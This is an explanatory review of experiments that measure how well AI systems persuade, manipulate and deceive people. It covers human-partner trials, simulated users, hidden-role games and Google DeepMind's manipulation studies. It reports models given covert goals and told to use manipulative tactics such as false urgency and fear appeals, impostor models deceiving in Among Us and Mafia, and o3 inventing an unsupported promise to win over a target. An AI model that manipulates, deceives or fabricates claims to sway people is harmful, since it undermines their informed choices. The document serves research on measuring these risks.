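# Testing AI social reasoning, persuasion and deception with human partners

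## What these experiments test, and the terms they use

Experiments with human partners measure how well an AI system can reason about, persuade or deceive people. A human partner is a person who interacts live with the system, as its target, opponent, teammate or questioner. University psychologists run these experiments, as do AI companies and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, and the conversation is usually typed.

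Many tests of an AI's social skill use written questions or conversations between two programs instead of a human partner. These tests cost far less and put nobody at risk. They are enough for some purposes but misleading for others, because whether an argument persuades or a lie works depends partly on the person who hears it.

### The basic terms

Social reasoning, the broadest of these terms, means working out what is going on between people and acting on it. For example, a host might notice that two guests have stopped speaking to each other and seat them at opposite ends of the table. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which classifies model abilities, groups mental states, roles, norms and relationships under this heading. *AI GameStore* (2026) grades how much social reasoning a game demands of its player. The lowest level requires no thought about other minds,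 and the highest is something like leading a negotiation among several parties who hold different beliefs about one another's bottom lines.

Theory of mind is the narrower ability to understand others' behaviour through their beliefs, desires and knowledge. *CogToM* (2026), a large set of written test questions, gives an everyday example in which someone remarks on the temperature of the room and a colleague gets up to close the window. In the classic laboratory test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and does not see someone move it to a box. The person being tested must say where she will look for it, and the right answer is the basket. They can reach this answer by keeping Sally's belief apart from the facts. But *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can also reach it without thinking about beliefs, by using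 the rule of thumb that people look for things where they last saw them.

These experiments focus more on planning theory of mind, which means using a model of someone's mental states to choose actions that will change them. For example, someone trying to persuade a friend to go vegan would do well to first find out whether the friend worries about animals or the environment. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the Sally story to test this. The player is inside the scene and must move objects and characters until Sally holds the required belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of planting a false belief were about an eighth of its odds of answering the matching written questions correctly. The researchers could not confirm any difference for GPT-5. Performance on the two tasks can therefore differ, by an amount that depends on the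 model.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A dentist who talks a patient into flossing is using persuasion. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI that offers facts to help someone make a well-informed health decision with one that uses fear to push them into a bad one.

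That contrast is clear in extreme cases but disputed in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys several competing definitions, none generally accepted. Nagging and guilt trips, for example, usually count as manipulative even though almost everyone notices them, which is a problem for an influential account that treats manipulation as hidden influence. Experimenters avoid the dispute by listing tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), lists eight, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency.

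Deception is causing or trying to cause a false belief in someone, by lying, omission or misleading framing. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives an example of deception without a lie. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, although she had a date with him the night before.

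### Why a false statement does not establish deception

A researcher can check a statement against the facts, but establishing deception also requires knowing what the hearer came to believe and having some account of what the speaker intended. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This makes "deceive" a success verb, unlike "lie". A child who falsely claims to have no homework has lied even if nobody believes it. Experimenters have good reason to study failed attempts too, so it is practical to count all attempts as deception and report separately how often they worked.

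The hearer's belief is easier to establish than the speaker's aim, since a researcher can ask the hearer. The aim is especially hard to establish when the speaker is a language model. The model may be mistaken, or its training may have fixed in place a false output that has little connection to anything the model could be said to believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises both possibilities. Jokes and role play, two of the innocent cases in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), also produce falsehoods without deceit.

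One response is to leave intention out of the definition. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines an AI as deceptive if its signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and to act in ways that benefit the system. This makes deception measurable but blurs the line between a system that misleads on purpose and one whose errors happen to benefit it. Experimenters can instead assign the AI a goal. In a hidden-role game such as Mafia, Werewolf or Avalon, some players conceal which side they are on. The rules give those players a reason to mislead, and the researcher knows who they are.

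### Kinds of test, from cheap to expensive

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Gausen ranks five methods for studying influence by their complexity and the resources they demand. From lowest to highest, they are refusal benchmarks, automated conversations with a simulated user, red teaming (in which experts try to provoke bad behaviour), monitoring of real chat logs, and randomised trials with human participants. The ranking by resources is only rough in the middle. Research on theory of mind and on games adds a few more methods.

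Written questions are the easiest tests to run. *CogToM* could test 22 models this way, with a fixed answer key. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a model taking such a test is an observer reading a story, whereas in conversation it has to act on its reading of the other party. Gong, Chen and colleagues took four techniques that raise scores on written theory-of-mind tests and tried them in dialogue. The techniques brought some gain in emotional support, but no reliable gain on goal-directed work such as mathematics and coding.

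Refusal tests measure whether a model will agree to attempt something harmful. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) told models to argue for 600 claims, ranging from the merits of cake over pie to the abduction of strangers. A simulated user played the listener, and a separate model judged whether each message contained an attempt to persuade. This measures propensity, which is how often a model uses a tactic, but not efficacy, which is how much the tactic changes what people believe or do. They justify this choice by arguing that experiments on people are costly and ethically difficult for such topics, and that an attempt that seems to fail may still sway vulnerable people who were not in any study.

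Researchers can also let models play against each other. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. The impostors mostly hedged and stayed vague and rarely told outright falsehoods, so a simple count of false statements would have missed most of the deception. Evasion seldom helped them win. But every player was the same model, Llama 3.2, so the win rates measure how well it deceives copies of itself.

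A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the part of a person. It can run many conversations quickly, but it is too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly, volunteered more information at the start and pushed back less when things went wrong. They also often gave the AI higher ratings. Akbulut and colleagues found a related problem: their model used manipulative tactics more often in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real participants.

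A scripted partner responds by fixed rules, so the experimenter knows exactly what can change its choice. Moore and colleagues built one that chooses among three policy proposals. It has fixed preferences and lacks four of the nine relevant facts. Revealing two particular facts makes it choose the persuader's proposal, but revealing all of them makes it choose a different one, and flattery and eloquence have no effect. A persuader who cannot see the program's preferences or which facts it has must therefore ask about them, then choose what to reveal. A scripted partner is less realistic than a person, and the same persuader model performed very differently when people replaced the program. Tests that use play between models, simulated users or scripted partners are all AI-only tests, in which every party is an AI system or a program.

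Having people judge transcripts takes fewer resources than having them act as partners. Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, and more from experts, to check an automatic judge of manipulative tactics. The judge found such tactics in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when the instructions only gave the model a covert goal. Transcripts are good evidence of which tactics a model used but poor evidence of whether they worked. In the same study, the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success.

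Experiments with live human partners cost the most. Gausen argues that they are worth the expense because influence depends on more than the model's replies: people differ in susceptibility, the setting affects how serious the influence is, and effects can grow with repeated exposure. Akbulut and colleagues' results are consistent with the first two points. Across 10,101 participants, outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the AI's effects varied between public policy, finance and health. For repeated exposure, Gausen describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people, who sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, which a single session could not have revealed. Gausen calls randomised trials the gold standard for measuring outcomes, which seems right, but they cannot ethically cover persuasion towards serious harm, so refusal tests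 are still needed.

### The roles a person can take

| Role | What the person does | What the result shows about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Talks with the AI, and states a belief or makes a choice before and after | How far it can move people |
| Rival persuader | Does the AI's job under the same rules | Whether it beats a person at that job |
| Liar | Hides a fact or an allegiance from the AI | How well it spots lies or draws out secrets |
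| Lie detector | Questions the AI and decides what to believe | How well its false account holds up |
| Teammate | Works with the AI towards a shared goal | Whether it reads a partner well enough to help |
| Opponent | Plays against the AI to win | Whether its social skills work on someone who resists and adapts |

One study can include people in several of these roles. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited both targets and rival persuaders, who ranged from ordinary crowd-workers to champion debaters. The rivals provide a human baseline, which is the result people achieve in the AI's place under the same rules. On a 100-point scale, AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

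In the Avalon games of *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025), all the AI agents played on the good side with one human teammate, against people on the evil side who had to lie to them. Participants in *Who are you?* (2026) had the role of lie detector. They questioned an AI built to impersonate a particular author, but did not know that any player was an AI. Gausen mentions games that put people in the liar's role by giving them a reason to keep a secret from an AI partner.

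### Three safeguards

Random assignment means that participants are matched with partners by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, in stubbornness as well as age, so a clear difference between them at the end is evidence that the partner caused it.

A control group goes through the same procedure without the element being tested. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, which separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of chatting and answering the same question twice. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the control group read information cards that favoured one side, so the results compare talking with an AI to reading.

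Preregistration means publicly filing hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data, which stops researchers from later choosing whichever analysis gives the result they want. Moore and colleagues preregistered a prediction that OpenAI's model o3 would beat chance against the scripted partner even when it had to discover what the partner knew and wanted, but they reported that it did not.

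### An invented example

The following experiment and its numbers are made up. Researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support closing a shopping street to cars, and whether it does better than a person. They preregister their plan and recruit 900 adults through an online panel. Everyone consents to a typed conversation with a partner who may be a person or an AI. The researchers don't tell participants which it is, a practice called blinding.

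Each participant rates the closure from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns 300 people to an AI instructed to argue for the closure, 300 to a paid human persuader with the same instructions, and 300 to an AI that chats about cooking. After ten minutes, participants rate the closure again and decide whether to give part of a £2 bonus to a campaign for it. Fifty-four people drop out. The researchers check whether this attrition, the loss of participants between the start and the analysis, was higher in one group than in the others.

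Suppose ratings rose on average by 9 points after the persuasive AI, by 6 after the human persuader and by 1 after the talk about cooking. Subtracting the control group's 1 point gives an effect of 8 points for the AI and a human baseline of 5. Participants then guess whether their partner was a person. The researchers debrief them only after this guess, revealing who the partner was and what instructions it had, correcting any false claims from the conversation, and offering to delete the data of anyone who objects.

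## Deciding whether the question needs a human partner

Human partners are expensive, so it is worth asking at the start whether the question needs them. In most cases, this depends on whether the question is about the model's behavior or its effect on people. An AI-only test may be enough to show what a model tends to do, but it can't show on its own what happens to a person or whether a tactic works on people. For example, a researcher can use simulated conversations to count how often a sales chatbot resorts to false urgency, but would need human participants to learn whether false urgency makes people buy.

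Akbulut and colleagues made this division in their research on manipulation. They measured propensity as a proxy for harm in the process of influence and, separately, efficacy as a proxy for harm in its outcome. The rule includes "may" because even a count of what a model does can depend on its partner, as their synthetic dialogues showed.

Other questions concern a particular skill, such as whether a model can find out what someone knows before arguing with them. A human partner can be the wrong choice for these questions because people tend to help the model. A scripted partner that responds only to the skill being tested shows more clearly whether the model has it.

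| Question | Example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model tend to do? | How often does it use false urgency? | Simulated users or other models, checked against some real conversations |
| Does it have a particular skill? | Does it find out what its partner knows? | A scripted partner that responds to nothing else |
| Does a tactic work on people? | Does false urgency make people buy? | Human partners |
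| Is it better at this than a person? | Does it outsell a salesperson? | Human partners, with people also doing the AI's job |
| Would it attempt serious harm? | Does it agree to argue for a crime? | Refusal tests with simulated users |

In their research on planning theory of mind, Moore and colleagues had one AI model play the same game with a scripted partner and with human partners. Whether the model did better than human persuaders depended on which type of partner was used.

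### A game that punishes telling everything

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the game, which is called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals on a topic such as AI policy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things. In the AI policy version, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of the resulting facts, but the target knows only five. The target is scripted. It scores each proposal by adding a point for each effect it likes and subtracting one for each it dislikes, ignoring any effects it has not learned, and picks the proposal with the highest total.

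Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust, and the persuader wants it to choose proposal A. The target does not yet know that A speeds up development, that B does too and also raises trust, or that C reduces safety. The totals below are made up to fit an example from the research.

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its original five facts | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
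| Also that A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All nine facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Revealing everything fails because it includes the merits of B. Praising only A also fails, because A and C then tie at one point each and the program breaks ties in favour of its earlier choice. To succeed, the persuader has to reveal the two helpful facts and say nothing about B.

In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target program likes and which facts it has, so the persuader can win with a single well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither, and the program answers questions truthfully but gives no information unless asked.

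Chance in this game is much lower than one in three. A persuader who reveals facts at random must hit both helpful facts and avoid both harmful ones, while the other five make no difference. If the persuader reveals *n* facts, possibly with repeats, the probability of winning is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the chance that both helpful facts are among the rest. The probability peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* is 6. Moore and colleagues used the rounder figure of 10% as their benchmark for the scripted target.

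The experiment compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with 124 people from the earlier study, over about 200 games in each condition. In the hidden condition, people won 29% of games and o3 won 6%, which is no better than chance. In the revealed condition, people won 22% and o3 won 65%. o3 was far better than people at working out which facts would sway a target when it was given the target's mental state, but it did not reliably find out that information itself. In hidden games, o3 shared 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions on average, while people shared 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions.

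### The same game with people as targets

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people. In a role-play experiment with 152 participants, targets were assigned values ("you like safety, dislike speed") and could earn a bonus by choosing according to them. In another experiment, with 79 different participants, targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Targets did not know whether a person or o3 was persuading them.

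| Target | Condition | Human persuaders won | o3 won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Hidden | 29% | 6% |
| Scripted program | Revealed | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34% | 51% |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37% | 43% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 54% | 94% |

With human targets, o3 no longer trailed in the hidden condition, but its leads there (51% to 34% and 43% to 37%) were not statistically significant. Its leads in the revealed condition were significant, although the one with people's own values falls just short after correction for the number of hypotheses. The groups were small, with 18 to 62 games each after exclusions, and the 94% figure is 17 games out of 18.

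o3's success rate was 6% against the program and 51% against people, a difference too large to attribute to small samples. The figures come from separate experiments with slightly different wording, so part of the difference could have other causes, but it is enough to show the danger of relying on either test alone. Someone who saw only the scripted games would conclude that o3 was a poor persuader whenever it had to find out what its target thought. The human games alone might lead someone to credit it with inferring what people think, even though it won half of the hidden role-play games while asking about the target's knowledge or values only 0.4 times per game.

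### Why people were easier to move

To find out what had changed, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen given the facts that persuaders revealed to people. In the hidden role-play games, it would have picked the persuader's proposal only 2% of the time, whether the persuader was a person or o3. When targets acted on their own values, it would have picked the proposal 4% of the time for human persuaders and 12% for o3 across both conditions. The actual success rates were 45% for human persuaders and 66% for o3.

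The role-play results suggest a milder explanation for this than that people fell for rhetoric. Targets made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, an equally good choice in 20% and a better one in 19%, and almost never did worse. Part of the gap comes from ties, where the program keeps its choice but a person who sees nothing to lose may go along with the request. Targets did not do especially well either, earning an average bonus of nine cents when finding the best option paid a dollar a game.

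Moore and colleagues also point out that people volunteer information. A target who asks which plan would do most for the environment reveals a preference, which makes a hidden game more like a revealed one, where o3 excels. These hints cannot be the whole explanation, because if o3 had used them to pick the right facts, those facts would have worked on the program as well.

Some of the persuasion must therefore have worked in ways that the program ignores. In one conversation, o3 seemed to try to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. In another, about ocean energy, it promised that 2% of project revenue would go to restoring kelp and coral. Nothing in the game supported this promise, since the persuader's facts covered only whether each proposal raised or lowered energy production, marine health and local income. A persuasion test with human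 targets can become partly a test of fabrication, and researchers need to read the transcripts to notice this.

The further suggestion that people tolerate or even reward long messages has weaker support. In the role-play games, o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, but longer messages were associated with lower success after controlling for who was persuading. Because o3 wrote nearly all the long messages, the analysis can hardly separate the effect of length from the effects of o3's other characteristics.

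The researchers favor the explanation that o3 failed against the program because it associates cues with responses and lacks a causal model of other minds. They concede that o3 could also have had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of information, or been poorly suited to a partner that never volunteers anything. The program also relied on GPT-4o to identify the facts in each message, and in a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that revealed something.

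The 2025 study gives another reason for caution. Moore and colleagues tested an older model, o1-preview, which won about 20% of hidden games under the standard instructions. It won 60% when the instructions included an example of a successful game, and 80% when it had to choose each move from a fixed menu that included asking questions. These variants had only 20 games each, and a plain hint to ask questions did not help. Still, the results suggest that o1-preview failed partly because it did not recognise that the game called for questions. The same may be true of o3, and the 6% should not be assumed to hold for current models.

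The choice of test doesn't depend on which of these explanations is right, because o3's success rate with the program did not predict its success rate with people.

### Simulated users as stand-ins

A simulated user is more flexible than a script and cheaper than a person. Early results were encouraging, but *Is this the real life?* (2024) showed that some of that success depended on how researchers had set up the simulations. In one common setup, a single model writes every side of the conversation, so it has access to everyone's private information. When separate agents each had only their own private information, they struggled to reach their social goals, and their conversations were less natural. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but the mistake is still easy to make, so researchers should never let a simulated target see the persuader's instructions.

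More recent studies have tested whether models change their minds in response to the same arguments as people. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges and publicly mark any reply that changes their view. They paired each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful reply to the same post, then asked eight models to play the poster and judge every reply separately. The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

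Part of this disagreement comes from the difficulty of the task, since another person might also struggle to guess whether a stranger had changed their mind. But the models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted many arguments that had failed with the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected many that had worked, so a persuader could look strong against one and weak against the other. Using several simulators would not necessarily cancel the errors, because the models' judgments matched each other considerably more than they matched people's. For example, people responded to replies that brought in new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

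*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models could not reproduce participants' starting views. Simulated changes of opinion differed significantly from real ones unless the researchers gave the models those views. Even then, the models changed their views more often and in smaller steps than people did, and they failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing.

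The choice of simulated target can change how persuaders rank. The most worrying evidence comes from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from MindGames. It compares five leading language models and a program that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary simulated targets changed their beliefs more in response to this program than to GPT-5, and the program ranked second of the six persuaders. It ranked last with a different simulated target, which stored its beliefs as linked probabilities and updated them by rule. The program was never tested on people, so we can only reasonably assume that they would have resisted it.

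The rule-based target also shows how a simulation can look human without predicting what a particular human will do. A model judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulated target. But when the researchers compared the simulations with actual participants' beliefs, the rule-based target's average error was 0.143, barely lower than the ordinary target's 0.145.

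Some evidence supports using simulated users. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) had the same AI persuader debate both with people and with simulated clients built from those people's descriptions of themselves. The persuader scored 7.85, 4.81 and 4.94 on three measures with people, and 7.50, 4.47 and 4.77 with the simulations. A detailed profile does seem to make simulated conversations more like those with people. But a model awarded these scores, so they measure how well the persuader appeared to perform, not whether the people and their simulations changed their minds to the same degree.

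Outside persuasion, tests with simulated users tend to overstate how well the AI does with people. In the customer-service tasks of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, the AI succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. An attempt to fix one simulator by rewriting its instructions made some of its behaviour more lifelike but lowered its overall resemblance to people from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index.

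The errors also vary by group, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated participants can also show effects that people do not. In *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples, depending on the model. If a team pilots its experiment on simulated people, some of its promising findings will probably disappear when it tests real people.

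A user simulator needs testing before its results can count as evidence about people. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) proposes checking whether the simulator leads to the right conclusions about which AI is better, and whether it behaves like the users it represents. The second check has to cover individuals as well as averages, because a simulated population can match real users on average while misrepresenting most of them individually.

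### When a model judges the deception

Researchers can also use a model instead of people to judge whether a deception would have worked. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), Kao, Vats and Davis ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten players, two mafia members and eight bystanders. They compared these with 28 human games from an existing dataset. GPT-4 Turbo then read the transcripts, with the players' roles removed, and guessed who the two mafia members were. It identified at least one in 52% of cases for the AI games and 59% for the human games, and both in 8% and 13%, respectively. Kao and colleagues concluded that language models are better than people at this kind of deception.

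That conclusion has little support. Random guessing would find at least one mafia member 38% of the time in the AI games and 40% in the human games, because the groups differed in size. Subtracting those rates shrinks the gap from about 6 percentage points to 4. The averages also count most games several times, since the judge guessed again after each day of play, and the study reports no significance test. On the fourth day the result reversed, with the judge finding a mafia member in 7 of 9 AI games and 5 of 8 human ones. Those samples are tiny, but they contradict the claim that the pattern held on every day.

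The transcripts were hardly comparable either. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6, and the AI games had nearly four times as many messages, so an AI game ran to very roughly 30,000 words and a human game to 430. Kao and colleagues reply that the judge was not overwhelmed, because its guesses improved as it read further. But later days also bring more votes and eliminations, which could help the judge even if it was struggling with the conversation.

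The larger problem is that no AI player lied to a person. GPT-4o's mafia members had to fool other copies of GPT-4o, whose similar writing style helped them blend in. A player who writes 110 words at a time would stand out immediately among people who type six.

A model judge can show whether a transcript contains clues that the judge itself can use, and it can apply the same standard to thousands of transcripts. It deserves more trust when researchers can check it against a known outcome. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) did this with a set of social games and found that a model judge's scores agreed with the actual results in 92.5% of comparisons between players. Kao and colleagues had no comparable check on whether GPT-4 Turbo's guesses resemble a person's. Having people read the same transcripts would provide one, but finding out whether an AI can fool people during play requires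 games in which people play with AIs.

### What AI-only tests do better

For many questions an AI-only test is the better choice, partly because it costs less. He and colleagues ran 4,588 rounds of 22 games with ten models, and each model played every role against the others. Repeating this with people would take thousands of sessions, many with four to six players.

The range of games revealed differences that a single game would have missed. GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at Resistance when its task was to keep hidden spies off the team, but only average when it was a spy itself. The smallest model came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, a game of bluffing past an inspector. The rules decided who won, so nobody had to judge a transcript to produce the ratings. The ratings still depend on the opponents, since they measure how well each model plays against the other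 nine.

AI-only tests are also easy to repeat with one thing changed. Milkowski and Weninger ran 100 games of Among Us in each of 11 set-ups, varying the numbers of crew and impostors, and found that deception increased under social pressure. Testing new instructions on o1-preview took 20 games per version, and the model kept no memory between games. Human participants remember earlier games, so each new version of an experiment may need new participants.

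Some questions, such as whether the arguments in Kowal and colleagues' refusal tests would succeed, are too dangerous to test on people. Where people can safely take part, researchers can test with simulated users first and then with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulated users for a broad comparison of AI systems, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject area and includes both easy and hard cases. Researchers should then report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. In a persuasion study, the human part should include a persuader that ought to fail, such as Moore, Goodman and colleagues' repeating program, because if mere repetition works on simulated users, the simulated results for the serious contenders may also be wrong.

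## Choosing what to measure

Researchers should preregister their main measure of success, because different measures can favour different systems. An AI that is unusually good at changing opinions may be no better than others at getting people to act, and neither result shows whether the people it influenced ended up better informed.

### Stated belief and the persuasion effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion with ratings. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking with a language model. Ratings are inexpensive to collect, suit almost any topic and detect small shifts that a yes-or-no question would miss. But participants have nothing at stake when they give a rating. They may report a change because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find, and even a sincere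 change may never affect what they do.

The persuasion effect is the difference in mean outcome between the people who had the persuasive conversation and those who did not:

persuasion effect = mean outcome in the treated group − mean outcome in the control group

The outcome can be a final rating, a change in rating, or an action, such as whether someone signs a petition. If signing is coded as 1 and not signing as 0, the effect is a difference between two percentages.

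Without a control group, the average change from before to after includes the effects of everything else that happened between the two ratings. Ten minutes of thinking about a topic can shift people's views whatever their partner says. People whose first answer was unusually extreme also tend to give a more moderate one the second time (regression to the mean). These influences affect the control group too, so subtracting its average change from the treated group's removes them. It can't remove something that only the treated group experiences, such as the wish to please a partner who has been arguing hard for one side.

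The first rating is still worth collecting. It shows who already agreed, and adjusting for it makes the estimate more precise because people's starting views explain much of the variation in their final views.

The size of the measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message. A study whose control group read the message would therefore find less than a third of the effect it would find if the control group saw no persuasion.

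### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues' research, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, shows how much these choices matter. Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India, and all used Gemini 3 Pro. In the policy studies, participants considered a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with cash payments. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects or less risk.

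About a third of participants talked with a model that had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a model that had only the covert goal and was told not to deceive them. The rest read cards that favoured one side.

The researchers counted two kinds of belief change on a 100-point scale. A belief "flipped" if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or the cards argued for. It "strengthened" if the person started out neutral or already leaning that way and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. These thresholds make the results easy to read but discard information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip and a move from 5 to 45 isn't counted at all.

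Researchers also tested action in two ways for each topic. They asked participants to make a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or consult an adviser, and to give up or risk part of a bonus. The non-profits, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants learned this only at the debriefing.

The percentages below come from the numbers of participants in each group.

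| Subject | Outcome | AI told to manipulate | AI with covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Agreed to sign petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| | Donated from bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
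| | Invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| | Belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| | Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| | Spent bonus on a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the AI did significantly better than the cards on three of the four outcomes. The exceptions were donations and requests for a financial adviser. In health, neither version significantly affected what people did.

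Before-and-after change can be a misleading measure of persuasion. Compared with the cards, the AI with only a covert goal was 25 percentage points ahead at strengthening beliefs in finance and 8 points behind in health, even though it strengthened beliefs in more cases in health (50%) than in finance (42%). Participants may have found the health cards, which were written as reviews from a focus group, more convincing than the finance cards, which were written as analysts' opinions, so any ranking of the three subjects depends partly on the cards.

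Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who experienced it divided by the number who did not. In finance, the odds of a strengthened belief were 4.76 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards, but the probability was only about three times as high (49% versus 17%).

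### Did manipulative tactics predict success?

Researchers can also measure features of the conversation by counting the manipulative tactics, factual claims or questions in a transcript. These counts don't rely on what participants say about themselves, but they only describe what the AI did and don't show whether it worked.

Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity as the share of the model's replies containing at least one of their eight manipulative tactics, and efficacy as the change in beliefs and actions relative to the cards. They argue that propensity matters even when manipulation fails, because trying to manipulate someone disrespects their ability to reason and decide.

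Their finding that propensity did not reliably predict efficacy rests mainly on the public policy conversations, the only ones in which they counted tactics. In those conversations, explicit instructions more than tripled the share of manipulative replies, but the two versions of the AI did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance and health, the AI with explicit instructions did better on three of the eight outcomes, all changes of belief. Without counts of tactics for the finance and health conversations, it is impossible to tell whether the tactics were responsible.

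Results for individual tactics were also mixed. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. No tactic was significantly associated with action. These are only correlations, and the cause could run the other way. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the participant is already resisting.

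The counts are imperfect because they came from a model judge that was 95% accurate on clear examples but 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Experts and laypeople also hardly agreed with each other about difficult cases. Random counting errors would make any real link between tactics and success look weaker. The studies are therefore good evidence that counting tactics can't replace measuring persuasion, but weaker evidence that the tactics don't work.

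### Real choices

Signing a petition or giving away money is more convincing evidence of influence than a rating, because it requires more from the person. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on such actions, conducted for the UK AI Security Institute with 14,779 UK adults. Each participant was assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects from nuclear war to pig welfare. An AI tried to persuade participants to sign their petition without revealing this aim, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

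The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Participants who then said they were willing to sign could open a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Only those who completed every step counted as having signed.

The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news report on the institute's research, writes that the rate rose from about 21% to about 40%. That increase of about 19 points matches the second experiment, not the two combined.

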